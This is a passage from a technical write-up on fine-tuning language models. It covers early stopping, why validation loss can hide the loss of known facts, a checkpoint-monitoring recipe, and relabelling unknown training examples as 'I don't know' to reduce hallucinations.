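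Suppose the held-out set has 1,000 questions and the base model can answer 650 of them. The model will get nearly all the other 350 wrong at every checkpoint, since the training data do not contain the answers. Those questions lower all the scores by about the same amount, so they hardly affect which checkpoint scores best, but they do shrink the differences between checkpoints. A loss of 10 percentage points on the known questions lowers overall accuracy by 6.5 points here, and would lower it by only one point if the base model knew 100 of the 1,000 answers. Removing the unknown questions therefore makes the measurement more sensitive, but it is optional if the base model can answer most of the set. The developer should also measure accuracy rather than validation loss, which can be lowest at a different checkpoint.

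### What moves the stopping point

Developers of open models commonly fix the number of epochs for the whole dataset. Koh and colleagues list two epochs for OLMo 2, OLMo 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5, and four for Magistral. Their experiments show that the best number can differ widely between models. They fine-tuned six models on the same ten tasks, and average accuracy peaked after half an epoch for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, five epochs for Qwen 2.5 3B and 9.75 epochs for OLMo 2 1B. Model size did not predict the best stopping point, since Qwen 2.5 7B peaked after two epochs.

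The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each update. Kaplan and colleagues include it in a simplified model of how new facts interfere with stored ones:

Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η · √(S/d)) ).

Here g is a decreasing function, m is the margin by which the right answer outscores its closest competitor before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, and d is the length of the model's internal vectors. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared similarity to the stored fact's subject. In this formula, forgetting increases with the learning rate and the number of new facts, and facts with a small margin are forgotten first. Doubling the learning rate increases forgetting as much as quadrupling the number of equally similar new facts.

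Kaplan and colleagues use the formula to predict which settings cause more forgetting, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop. A lower learning rate also slows learning of the task, so it may delay the best checkpoint without improving it. The two main experiments are consistent with an earlier peak at a higher rate. PaLM 2-S, with a learning rate of 0.00001, peaked after processing roughly 31,000 to 61,000 examples, counting repeats. Qwen 2.5-1.5B, with a rate five times higher, peaked after 16,000 to 32,000. The models and batch sizes also differed, so the learning rate may explain only part of the gap.

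A larger dataset gives the model more updates per epoch, so if learning the task takes a certain number of updates, the model will learn it in fewer epochs. A larger dataset may also contain more unknown facts, so training for too long could do more damage. For both reasons, a developer who doubles the dataset should measure the stopping point again.

Repeating unknown facts in the dataset should also affect how soon they are memorized, although Gekhman and colleagues did not test this. The closest evidence is from pre-training. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people and found a long plateau before the models learned anything specific to individuals. The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and shortened when some people appeared more often than others. If fine-tuning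 behaves similarly, a model will memorize unknown facts in fewer epochs when the dataset has five paraphrases of each fact than when it has one. The developer would then need to check the model more often, since it might learn the task and start losing old facts within a single epoch.

In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, the model also lost known facts more slowly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. This gives the developer more time to stop training, but a stopping point found with LoRA would probably be too late for full fine-tuning.

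### When tasks need different amounts of training

Gekhman and colleagues warn that early stopping may work less well when a model is fine-tuned on many tasks at once, because each task can have a different best stopping point. Suppose a company trains a model to answer factual questions and to turn support calls into reports with a strict layout. The invented figures below give the percentage of known facts the model answers correctly and the percentage of its reports that have a valid layout.

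| Epoch | Known facts | Valid reports | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 93% | 62% | 77.5% |
| 3 | 90% | 78% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 85% | 86% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 88% | 84.0% |

The average is highest at epoch 4, when the model has lost 8 points on known facts. Stopping at epoch 2 would keep those facts but leave 38 percent of reports with an invalid layout. If the company counts facts twice as heavily as reports, epoch 3 has the highest weighted score, at 86.0 percent against 85.3 percent at epoch 4. The company has to decide how many wrong answers a valid report is worth, and using the simple average means choosing to weight the two scores equally.

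The same conflict appeared in the Alpaca experiment. Kaplan and colleagues chose the fourth epoch because a language-model judge preferred its responses most often, but accuracy on known facts had peaked an epoch earlier. By the fourth epoch, it had fallen 6.6 points, or about 15 of the 229 questions. The judge compared responses to only 200 instructions, and repeated scores for the same base model ranged from 37.8 to 39.8 percent, so the preference for epoch 4 over epoch 3 may be less reliable than the drop in accuracy.

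With ten tasks, the best stopping points can be far apart. When Koh and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra word problems, and after 2.75 epochs on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Stopping at the best point for AQUA-RAT would end training less than halfway to the best point for SciQ.

Removing a task from training changes the updates, and so changes when the remaining tasks peak. When Koh and colleagues removed one task out of ten, the best stopping points for the others shifted by 0.91 epochs on average. Their method, mSFT, therefore searches for the peaks again after each removal instead of relying on those recorded in a single trial run. It trains on all the remaining tasks, identifies the one that peaked first, returns to the checkpoint where that task peaked, and continues without it.

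Across six models, mSFT raised average accuracy from 61.9 to 63.7 percent compared with a single stopping point for all tasks. Mathematical tasks gained 3.0 points, while science and knowledge tasks gained 0.7. Training on the tasks one after another, with a separate stop for each, reached 59.7 percent, which was worse than ordinary mixed training, because the model forgot earlier tasks. Koh and colleagues report accuracy on the same validation questions they used to choose checkpoints. This makes all the scores somewhat too high, and may favor mSFT because it involves more of these choices.

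The mSFT experiments did not measure induced hallucinations. In principle, though, a developer could use mSFT to drop the fact-heavy part of a dataset once accuracy on known facts peaks, while continuing to train on report layouts. This would remove the unknown facts in that part before the model memorized most of them. Other parts may also contain unknown facts, so the developer would still have to monitor the held-out facts until training ends.

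### Facts outside the training relations

The best checkpoint for the kinds of facts in the held-out set may not be the best for other kinds. Gekhman and colleagues also tested on seven relations absent from training, where the largest drop was 6 points, compared with 14 on the training relations, which gives some idea of how much the results can differ. They set aside 12 relations for this test but removed five that were too similar to the training relations. For example, a question about where someone died might draw on the same knowledge as one about where they were born.

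Their regression for the unseen relations was

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 · (fitted known / N) − 3.0 · (fitted unknown / N),

with an R² of 0.95. Both coefficients are less than half the size of those for trained relations, 7.3 and −8.3. Suppose a model trained on a half-unknown set has fitted all the known examples and goes on to fit 90 percent of the unknown ones. Predicted accuracy falls by about 1.4 points on unseen relations and 3.7 on trained ones.

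The development set contained only trained relations, and Gekhman and colleagues note that it may not give the best stopping point for untrained relations. The regression coefficients give little reason to expect a very different stopping point, because the benefit of fitting known examples and the harm of fitting unknown ones shrink by a similar proportion on untrained relations. But a regression over many checkpoints can hide differences of an epoch or two. A developer whose users will ask about many subjects can check for this with little extra work by adding held-out questions on subjects absent from the training data and plotting their accuracy separately.

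### When old facts disappear first

Early stopping works only if some useful training happens before the damage. Zucchet and colleagues found a case where this does not happen. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and home city. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people and measured how well it could still fill in the facts about the original ones.

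The model's performance on people it had already learned about collapsed within the first few hundred updates, before it had learned much about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model eventually learned the new facts, but only after much more training. Before fine-tuning, it made confident, wrong predictions about people it had never seen, so it had many errors to correct at once.

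Stopping early would not help here. Early stopping worked best for PaLM 2-S after about 240 to 480 updates, but by that point this model had already lost much of its old knowledge. The checkpoint with the best recall of old facts would be the one from before fine-tuning, which has learned nothing from the new data.

Zucchet and colleagues also tried replay, which means mixing old training data into the new, and varied how often biographies of the original people appeared during fine-tuning. Replay reduced the final loss and helped the model recover old facts, but the early drop still occurred. Fine-tuning only on people from the original data caused no such drop, so the damage came from the new people rather than from resuming training. In one test, further training on 120,000 rarely seen people raised the model's accuracy on them from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

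The absence of known examples can't fully explain why this small model lost facts so early while PaLM 2-S and Qwen 2.5-1.5B lost them late. PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6 percent of HighlyKnown questions correctly at the early stop when its training set was entirely unknown. The small model also had no new format to learn, because its fine-tuning biographies looked like its pre-training ones. PaLM and Qwen had to learn to give a short answer to a bare question, which improved their scores at first. The small model had also learned only biographies, so the new people closely resembled everything it had stored, which would increase interference if Kaplan and colleagues are right. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference matters most.

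Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found another condition that can cause early forgetting. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people only. When the new people's answers overlapped with those of both groups, the model forgot old facts slowly and steadily. When they overlapped only with group B's, recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered, and then slowly declined again.

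They explain this with a small network in which the vector for each subject is

k = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · e,

where μ is common to all subjects, e is specific to one, and α sets how much they have in common. While the model learns new facts, the internal state for an old subject changes at a rate of approximately −α · δ, where δ is the average error gradient over the new facts. If the new answers are all of a similar kind, their errors push in the same direction and δ is large. If the answers are varied, the errors mostly cancel.

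For example, a company might fine-tune a model on the home towns of staff who all live in Norway. The model could start to favor Norwegian towns for every question about where someone lives, well before it learned which employee lives where. In the small network, this shared shift hides old answers without erasing them. Once the network learns the individual new facts, the shift interferes with those too, and further training partly reverses it.

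This makes a fixed early stop risky, because training could end when the collapse is at its worst. Waiting may not help much either, because the transformer's recovery was incomplete and depended on when the model learned the new facts, not on a set number of updates. In a pretrained language model, Palit and colleagues saw old facts recover only when the new subjects could not be used to guess their answers. Real names often can be, as a name like Ingrid Solvang suggests a Norwegian birthplace.

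*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that early drops often come from disrupted task alignment, where the model keeps its knowledge but no longer applies it properly. Such a model may be easier to repair than one that has lost the knowledge, but users who ask it questions during the collapse still get wrong answers.

A developer can detect an early collapse by measuring the base model's accuracy on known facts, with solved examples in the prompt if the model needs them, and then measuring it again every few dozen updates at the start of training. If accuracy falls immediately and does not recover, no later checkpoint will solve the problem, and removing the unknown examples is a better choice than stopping early.

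### What an early stop gives up

Like filtering, early stopping is a poor choice for a developer who wants the model to learn new facts. In Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment, full training taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B 94.6 percent of 8,000 unknown facts. Stopping at the peak would have left most of those facts unlearned.

Stopping early can also leave some skills only partly learned. The closest available measurement of this effect is the 1.8-point gain Koh and colleagues got from separate stopping points, although that gain combines the benefits of training slow tasks longer and stopping fast ones sooner. Each of their tasks had its own dataset and test, but in ordinary instruction data, a skill such as filling in an unusual form or refusing a particular request may appear in only a few dozen examples. After two epochs, the model has seen each of those examples only twice, and the average over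 the whole held-out set would hardly change if it had not learned the skill. Developers who care about such a skill should test it separately and add more examples of it before training, so that the model can learn it before the stop.

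## Why validation loss can hide the harm, and what to measure instead

How well early stopping works depends on the measure used to pick the checkpoint. This is usually validation loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the reference answers of held-out examples. Validation loss is easy to compute because the model only has to score existing text and nobody has to grade an answer. But it can keep falling while the model gets worse at questions it used to answer correctly. It can also rise while the model's answers improve, which gives developers a reason to ignore it.

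### A falling average over known and unknown questions

Suppose a validation set has 100 questions with one-token answers. The base model knows 40 of them and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.90. It doesn't know the other 60 and gives each correct answer a probability of 0.001. After some fine-tuning, these probabilities are 0.70 and 0.01.

| | 40 known questions | 60 unknown questions | Mean loss over all 100 |
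|---|---|---|---|
| Before | probability 0.90, loss 0.11 | probability 0.001, loss 6.91 | 4.19 |
| After | probability 0.70, loss 0.36 | probability 0.01, loss 4.61 | 2.91 |

The mean loss falls by almost a third, but if the model samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities, it now gets about 28 of the known questions right instead of 36. It gains less than one correct answer on the unknown questions.

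This happens because loss depends on ratios between probabilities. Raising an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers its loss by 2.3, although the model will still get it wrong 99 times out of 100. Lowering an answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.70 raises its loss by only 0.25. In this example, the probability of every known answer could fall to about 0.03 before the mean loss returned to its starting value.

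If the probability of every known answer fell to exactly 0.70, a model that always gives its most probable answer would still get them all right. Real damage is probably less even. If 30 of the known answers stayed at 0.90 and the other ten fell to 0.10, their average probability would also be 0.70, and the mean loss would still fall, to 3.02. But the model would probably get ten questions wrong that it used to get right.

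The example assumes that the correct answers to unknown questions become more likely, even though the training data don't contain them. This can happen as the model learns what an answer looks like. A base model may follow a question about a birthplace with another question, so every town starts out unlikely. Training on other birthplaces makes all towns more likely, including the right one. Zucchet and colleagues saw a similar phase when they pre-trained their small transformer on invented biographies. The transformer learned how common each attribute value was before it learned anything about a particular person.

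Validation loss is probably most misleading when the validation set contains the same new facts as the training set. A company might have five paraphrases of every fact about its products and split them at random, so that most facts end up in both sets. Validation loss then falls as the model memorizes the new facts, even though the developer wanted to stop training before that happened.

Zucchet and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly. In the run where their small model forgot the old people before it learned the new ones, they tracked a separate loss for each group. A developer whose validation set covered only the new people would eventually have seen the loss improve, but only after the model had lost much of what it knew. The loss on the old people showed the damage clearly, so the problem was which questions the validation loss averaged over. If anything, the loss on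 the old people overstated the damage, because the model could still recall some facts about them even when that loss had risen almost to the level of a model that knows nothing about individuals.

Gekhman et al. and Kaplan et al. tracked accuracy instead of validation loss in their experiments on pre-trained language models. The claim that validation loss can fall while such a model loses known facts is therefore partly an inference from the arithmetic and a small synthetic case.

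### Style tokens in long answers

Long answers add another kind of averaging. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a common form of validation loss that pools the tokens of all the responses:

validation loss = −(1/N) · Σ_i Σ_j log p(y_ij | x_i, y_i1 … y_i(j−1)),

where i runs over the examples, j over the tokens of each response, and N is the total number of response tokens. A 500-token essay therefore has a hundred times the weight of a 5-token answer, and within the essay the word "the" counts as much as a birth year.

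In an invented example, a 200-token biography has five tokens that state facts the base model knows. During fine-tuning, the probability of each of those five tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.20. The other 195 tokens are phrasing and layout, and their average loss improves slightly, from 1.00 to 0.95. The average loss per token for the whole biography therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.97, although the model may now get all five facts wrong. It is unclear how often real runs behave this way, but fine-tuning does teach style and format early, so a small improvement spread over many tokens seems plausible.

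The make-up of a dataset also affects its loss, largely regardless of the model. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) fine-tuned nine models from two families on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Within each family, the number of training tokens accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in final loss. They concluded that absolute losses can't be compared across datasets.

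Developers who filter long answers can run into the same problem. If they remove the unknown claims from the validation set as well as the training set, the loss falls simply because many of the least predictable tokens are gone. They need to use the same validation text to score the models trained on filtered and unfiltered answers.

### Reference answers and generated answers

Validation loss depends on the probability of the reference answer, but users receive whatever the model generates. In Kaplan and colleagues' simplified model, a fact is forgotten when a wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. Suppose a language model is asked which country Milan is in. Before fine-tuning, it gives Italy a probability of 0.40 and Greece 0.25. Afterwards, it gives Italy 0.45 and Greece 0.50. The loss on this question falls from 0.92 to 0.80 because Italy has become more probable, but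 the model now answers Greece.

Validation loss can't reflect errors that build on one another in a long answer. To compute the loss, training software gives the model the correct preceding text at every step, a procedure called teacher forcing. When the model writes its own answer, however, it has to continue from its own mistakes. If it opens a biography by calling an archer a singer, it will probably go on to invent her songs.

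Validation loss is also a poor measure of whether a model will decline a question. If every reference answer in the validation set states a fact, the loss measures how much probability the model assigns to those statements. It doesn't directly measure what the model does when asked about a person who doesn't exist.

### Confident guesses about unseen people

When a model can only guess at the answers, loss can be more informative than accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model during pre-training on 16,000 people it had never seen. A model with no information about these people can do no better than match how common each answer is in the population. With 100 equally common birthplaces, for example, this gives a loss of log 100, or about 4.6. A model that instead puts 90 percent of its probability on one town and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 6.8 on unseen people,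 because it is nearly always wrong. Both models have an accuracy of 1 percent.

The loss on unseen people rose above this no-knowledge level at about the time the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, which means the model had become overconfident about people it had not seen. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, and Zucchet and colleagues suggest that this gap could help detect fabricated answers. The gap may be a different size in a large language model than in this small one.

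Overconfidence raises validation loss, and learning the form of the answers lowers it. On a validation set with many unknown questions, the loss may therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. Either way, it is a poor measure of how well the model retains the facts it knew before fine-tuning.

### When loss rises and the answers improve

Overconfidence may also help explain the opposite divergence, where validation loss gets worse while answers improve. Suppose a model raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.70 to 0.99, which lowers the loss by 0.35. On a question it was already getting wrong, it lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.20 to 0.005, which raises the loss by 3.7. That increase outweighs ten improvements like the first, even though the model gives no more wrong answers than before.

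Developers have known for some time that validation loss and response quality don't always improve together. Chang and colleagues trace the observation to OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (2022) and to LIMA (2023), which fine-tuned a model on about a thousand carefully chosen examples. InstructGPT, LIMA and later papers therefore chose checkpoints with reward models, which score the quality of a response, or by the quality of generated answers. This is reasonable if the aim is better responses, but a developer may then keep training while validation loss rises, even though in a dataset with many unfamiliar facts the rise could be a real warning of hallucination.

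To compare signals for choosing a checkpoint, Chang and colleagues collected 75 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and commonsense questions, using seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and saved a checkpoint every 25 updates. Within a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 points of test accuracy. On average, the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss scored 0.76 points below the final checkpoint (95 percent interval, 0.22 to 1.32 points).

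They then compared loss with two signals that require the model to generate answers. One is accuracy on the validation questions. The other, checkpoint agreement, needs no reference answers. It picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. The table compares each choice with keeping the final checkpoint, first in 60 of the mathematical runs and then in 12 commonsense runs that they trained afterwards to check whether the pattern held.

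| Checkpoint chosen by | Mathematics: difference from final checkpoint | Commonsense: difference from final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 points | −0.96 points |
| Highest generated accuracy | +0.01 points | +0.09 points |
| Highest checkpoint agreement | +0.15 points | +0.12 points |

Choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy beat choosing by validation loss by an average of 0.71 points in mathematics and 1.05 in commonsense. However, neither generation-based signal clearly beat using the final checkpoint, since all four intervals for that comparison include zero. In mathematics, choosing by generated accuracy helped in 9 of the 19 training set-ups and hurt in 10.

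Part of the difficulty is that the checkpoint with the best score often got it just by chance. When Chang and colleagues chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions, it beat the final one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. More validation data helped somewhat. Compared with using 32 validation questions, using about 310 raised the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy by 0.32 points in mathematics, and using 1,024 raised it by 0.87 points in commonsense.

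These results don't justify keeping the final checkpoint when the training data contain unknown facts. Chang and colleagues trained for at most 756 updates on tasks that probably required few new facts, so further training was less likely to do harm. In Gekhman and colleagues' unfiltered runs, the final checkpoint was usually the worst. Checkpoint agreement could also be risky there, because the most common answer to a question may be wrong if most of the saved checkpoints come from after the damage.

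Some evidence also supports using validation loss. O'Neill and colleagues found that with the model, dataset and training recipe held fixed, lower validation loss went with higher judged quality. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with higher quality. The relationship did not hold across model families. Past about two epochs, validation loss worsened, judged quality did not improve, and the models got worse at following general instructions, so a rising loss was a useful reason to stop in that setting.

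O'Neill and colleagues had data that suited validation loss unusually well. A model had revised every training answer until it passed an evaluator built for the customer's task, and they used the same evaluator to judge the fine-tuned models. Giving such answers a higher probability should therefore make a model more likely to pass. With ordinary instruction data, lower loss does not guarantee better answers, and their tasks did not measure how well a model remembered old facts. A developer can reasonably use loss to compare learning rates within one recipe, but needs another measure to find out whether the model is losing facts.

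### Factual accuracy and preference on Alpaca

Judged preference isn't a safe substitute either. In Kaplan and colleagues' Alpaca run, the epoch the judge preferred came just after factual accuracy peaked. The table shows that accuracy throughout the run.

| Epoch | 0 (base model) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out known facts | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.3% | 86.9% | 80.3% | 79.5% |

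At the fourth epoch, the judge preferred the fine-tuned model's response to the dataset's reference answer 50.5 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with about 39 percent for the base model. A developer who looked only at preference would have chosen this checkpoint over the base model, even though it answered fewer known questions correctly.

A judge can easily miss this harm, because most instructions don't ask about the facts the model has lost. A fluent answer with a wrong date may also look as good as one with the right date, unless the judge knows or checks the date.

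The size of the drop in accuracy depends on the baseline. By the end of the run, accuracy was 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below the base model. The base model scored 82.1 percent, even though it had answered all these questions correctly during labeling, when each prompt contained solved examples. So some of the early gain probably came from learning to answer without such examples, and the peak is a better guide than the base model's score to how much the model could have retained.

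### How average accuracy hides losses

Scoring the answers a model generates solves the problem of scoring supplied text, but an average over all questions can still hide which ones the model gets wrong. Gekhman and colleagues trained one model on the natural mix of the four SliCK categories, and its overall test accuracy fell by just 1.7 points between the early stop and convergence.

| Test questions | Early stop | Convergence | Change in correct answers per 1,000 test questions |
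|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.0% | 95.5% | −6 |
| MaybeKnown | 67.6% | 61.7% | −14 |
| WeaklyKnown | 14.1% | 14.8% | +1 |
| Unknown | 1.8% | 2.5% | +3 |
| All | 43.5% | 41.8% | −17 |

The last column is estimated from each category's share of the whole dataset, so the rows do not add up exactly. For every 1,000 questions, the model lost about 20 correct answers in the two best-known categories and gained about four in the others. The gains on Unknown questions are probably lucky guesses, since the training data did not contain the answers. In the overall figure, those guesses partly offset the loss of facts that the model used to produce reliably.

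A test set made up only of HighlyKnown questions avoids this problem but may underestimate the harm. Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy fell more on MaybeKnown questions than on HighlyKnown ones in all three of their models. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell from about 63 to 45 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from about 68 to 49 percent for Qwen 2.5-7B, while both models lost only 11 to 12 points on HighlyKnown questions. Kaplan and colleagues think the model stores MaybeKnown facts less robustly, so a smaller disturbance is enough to make it miss them. Many of the facts users ask about are probably MaybeKnown.

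Even within one category, accuracy shows only the net change. If a model loses 30 correct answers and gains 30 others, its score stays the same, even though fine-tuning has induced 30 hallucinations. To count these, a developer has to save the fine-tuned model's answer to every question and compare it with the base model's.

### A monitoring recipe

A developer can address most of these weaknesses by asking the model four sets of short questions at each checkpoint. The set sizes below are suggestions for a medium-sized project.

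| Questions | Number | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown facts, held out | 500 | correct, wrong and unanswered |
| MaybeKnown facts, held out | 500 | correct, wrong and unanswered |
| Unknown examples from the training set | 300 | how many training answers the model reproduces |
| Invented people, places or products | 200 | how often the model answers, and with what probability |

The held-out questions should resemble what users will ask. The developer has to split the data by fact, so that all paraphrases of a fact are in the same set, either training or held-out. Chang and colleagues did the equivalent for mathematics by keeping all variants of an original question together.

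Finding enough known facts takes many more generated answers than monitoring them does. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 1,000 factual questions from Alpaca, of which 229 were HighlyKnown for their model. At that rate, finding 500 HighlyKnown questions would require about 2,200 candidates. Labeling each candidate with SliCK's full 170 answers would take about 374,000 answers in total. Monitoring ten checkpoints with 1,500 questions each would take 15,000, or about 4 percent as many.

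The model should answer every question in the format it will use after release, with the same prompt at every checkpoint. Fine-tuning can change a reply from "Bergen" to "She was born in Bergen", which exact-match scoring would count as a lost fact. Reading a few dozen answers newly marked wrong is a quick way to catch this.

To decide whether a drop is real, the developer can count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose that between two checkpoints the model goes from right to wrong on 30 of the 500 HighlyKnown questions and from wrong to right on ten. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time. With 20 lost and ten recovered, the figure is about 10 percent, and testing another checkpoint before acting would be worthwhile.

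The count of reproduced unknown examples shows whether memorization is the likely cause of a drop. If the count stays near zero, other possible causes to check are a learning rate that is too high or new answers that are all of one kind. A rise in unanswered known questions suggests the model has become too cautious, a particular risk when the training data include refusals.

Answers about invented people need more careful interpretation. Any specific answer is a fabrication, but a model that has never learned to decline may answer nearly all these questions at every checkpoint. In that case, the probability the model gives to its answers is more useful than the number of answers. If the model becomes almost as confident about invented people as about real ones, the confidence gap that Zucchet and colleagues observed is shrinking. Applying their result to large models in this way is a reasonable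 guess that still needs testing.

Developers can keep logging validation loss if they calculate it separately for each group of questions. Loss on known facts alone may even show the harm before accuracy does. If the probability of a correct answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60, it is still the model's most likely answer, so accuracy doesn't change, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

The developer also needs a measure of the task itself, such as the share of reports with a valid layout, and a limit on how many known facts the model may lose in exchange for better task performance. Setting the limit before training makes it harder to excuse a bad result afterwards. The best checkpoint's score on one set of questions is partly due to luck, so the developer should choose the checkpoint using half of the held-out facts and report its accuracy on the other half.

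## Relabelling unknown examples as "I don't know"

Relabelling trains the model to decline questions, which filtering and early stopping don't do. Once relabelled, the John Estes pair teaches it to answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a birth year.

Once examples are labelled as known or unknown, relabelling short answers takes little extra work, because every unknown example gets the same new answer. Much of the later work builds on R-Tuning, a method that Hanning Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, R-Tuning has the model answer each question once and treats a wrong answer as a sign that the model doesn't know.

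Versions of the method differ in whether they keep the original answer. Zhu and colleagues replace it, while *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes R-Tuning as adding an expression of uncertainty after it. In the second version, the unfamiliar fact still contributes to the loss, so the model can presumably still memorize it.

### Why models copy the answers to unfamiliar examples

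Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed an explanation of why relabelling should work. A model can't predict the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions, but it can still reduce its loss on them with one "blind guess" that it uses for them all:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimizes Σ loss(P, y_i),

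where i runs over the unfamiliar examples and P does not depend on the question. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the best P matches how often each answer occurs among those examples. If all of them have the answer "I don't know", P gives that reply a probability of 1. Kang and colleagues expected a fine-tuned model to fall back on the same guess when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues tested how the answers given for unfamiliar training examples affect a model's predictions on unfamiliar questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the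 questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C. The version of the paper published in 2025 adds supporting experiments on Mistral 7B.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and counted a question as unfamiliar if more than six of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong. One model, trained on the true answers to all the questions, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. Another, trained on "I don't know" for the unfamiliar questions, declined more often as the test questions became less familiar. A third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but for randomly chosen questions, and its rate of declining did not depend on how familiar a question was. Refusals in the training data therefore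 help only if they are given for unfamiliar questions.

The result also held for reinforcement learning. When a correct answer earned a reward of 2 and a wrong answer or a refusal earned −3, the model guessed at unfamiliar questions. When Kang and colleagues raised the reward for a refusal to 0, the model declined to answer them. Their account covers questions the model knows nothing about, but they leave open what happens with partly familiar ones, which cause most of the trouble with relabelling.

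### The test on a half-unknown set

Gekhman and colleagues took their half-unknown training set for PaLM 2-S and replaced the answer to every Unknown example with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions, and 61.8 percent of those answers were correct. At convergence, it answered 55.6 percent of the questions, and 61.8 percent of those answers were again correct.

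Without relabelling, the model answered every question, so the table converts both sets of results to shares of all test questions.

| Training answers and checkpoint | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, early stop | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Relabelled, early stop | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Original, convergence | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| Relabelled, convergence | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

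At the early stop, relabelling loses 6.7 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids 34.6 wrong ones. If a wrong answer costs k times what a correct one earns, relabelling gives the higher score when

36.3 − 22.4k > 43.0 − 57.0k, or k > 6.7/34.6 ≈ 0.19.

Relabelling is therefore worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the reward for a correct one. At convergence, the threshold is 0.11. Few applications other than trivia games have a penalty that low.

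The refusals were far from random. A model that declined the same share of questions at random would have answered only about 25 percent of the test questions correctly. But only about a third of the test questions were Unknown, so even if the model declined all of them, at least 8 of its 41 refusals per 100 questions were on facts that PaLM 2-S could at least sometimes produce.

Most of the benefit of relabelling at the early stop probably has little to do with hallucinations caused by fine-tuning. Relabelling avoided 34.6 wrong answers per 100 questions there, which is close to the number of Unknown questions, and the base model could never answer those. At convergence, it avoided 40.0 wrong answers per 100 questions. At most about 33 of these can have been on Unknown questions, so at least seven were on questions the base model could answer at least some of the time.

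The comparison also favours relabelling because the ordinary model could not decline to answer. A developer could instead measure that model's confidence in each answer and withhold those below a threshold. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that a threshold can be changed after training, while a model trained to abstain has a fixed answer rate. But in its preliminary experiments, a model trained with reinforcement learning made fewer errors than the starting model with a threshold when both answered the same share of questions. Gekhman and colleagues' 0.19 might be higher against a good threshold, but nobody seems to have tested this on their data.

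### Why the stopping point matters less

Between the early stop and convergence, the share of correct answers fell by 1.9 points with relabelling, compared with 4.2 points without it, and the share of wrong answers also fell slightly.

Stopping early probably helps less after relabelling because the model no longer has to memorize thousands of separate new facts. Every Unknown example has the same target, so the model can fit many of them by learning one habit, which is to decline when it can't recall an answer.

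Long training may still do some harm. To fit every example, the model has to learn which borderline questions to answer and which to refuse, even when they look alike. The share of unanswered questions rose from 41.3 to 44.4 percent by convergence, which is consistent with the model becoming slightly too cautious. This result comes from one model trained on one mixture, so a developer should keep counting refusals of known questions at each checkpoint.

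### Refusing questions the model could answer

Over-refusal means declining a question that the model could answer correctly before training. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, relabelling lowered accuracy from 45.05 to 28.57 percent on TriviaQA and from 24.65 to 15.93 percent on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

They attribute over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. A static conflict occurs when two very similar questions get different targets. For example, the model may know where one Norwegian painter was born but not another, so the first question keeps its answer and the second is relabelled "I don't know". A dynamic conflict occurs when the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but the target is still "I don't know".

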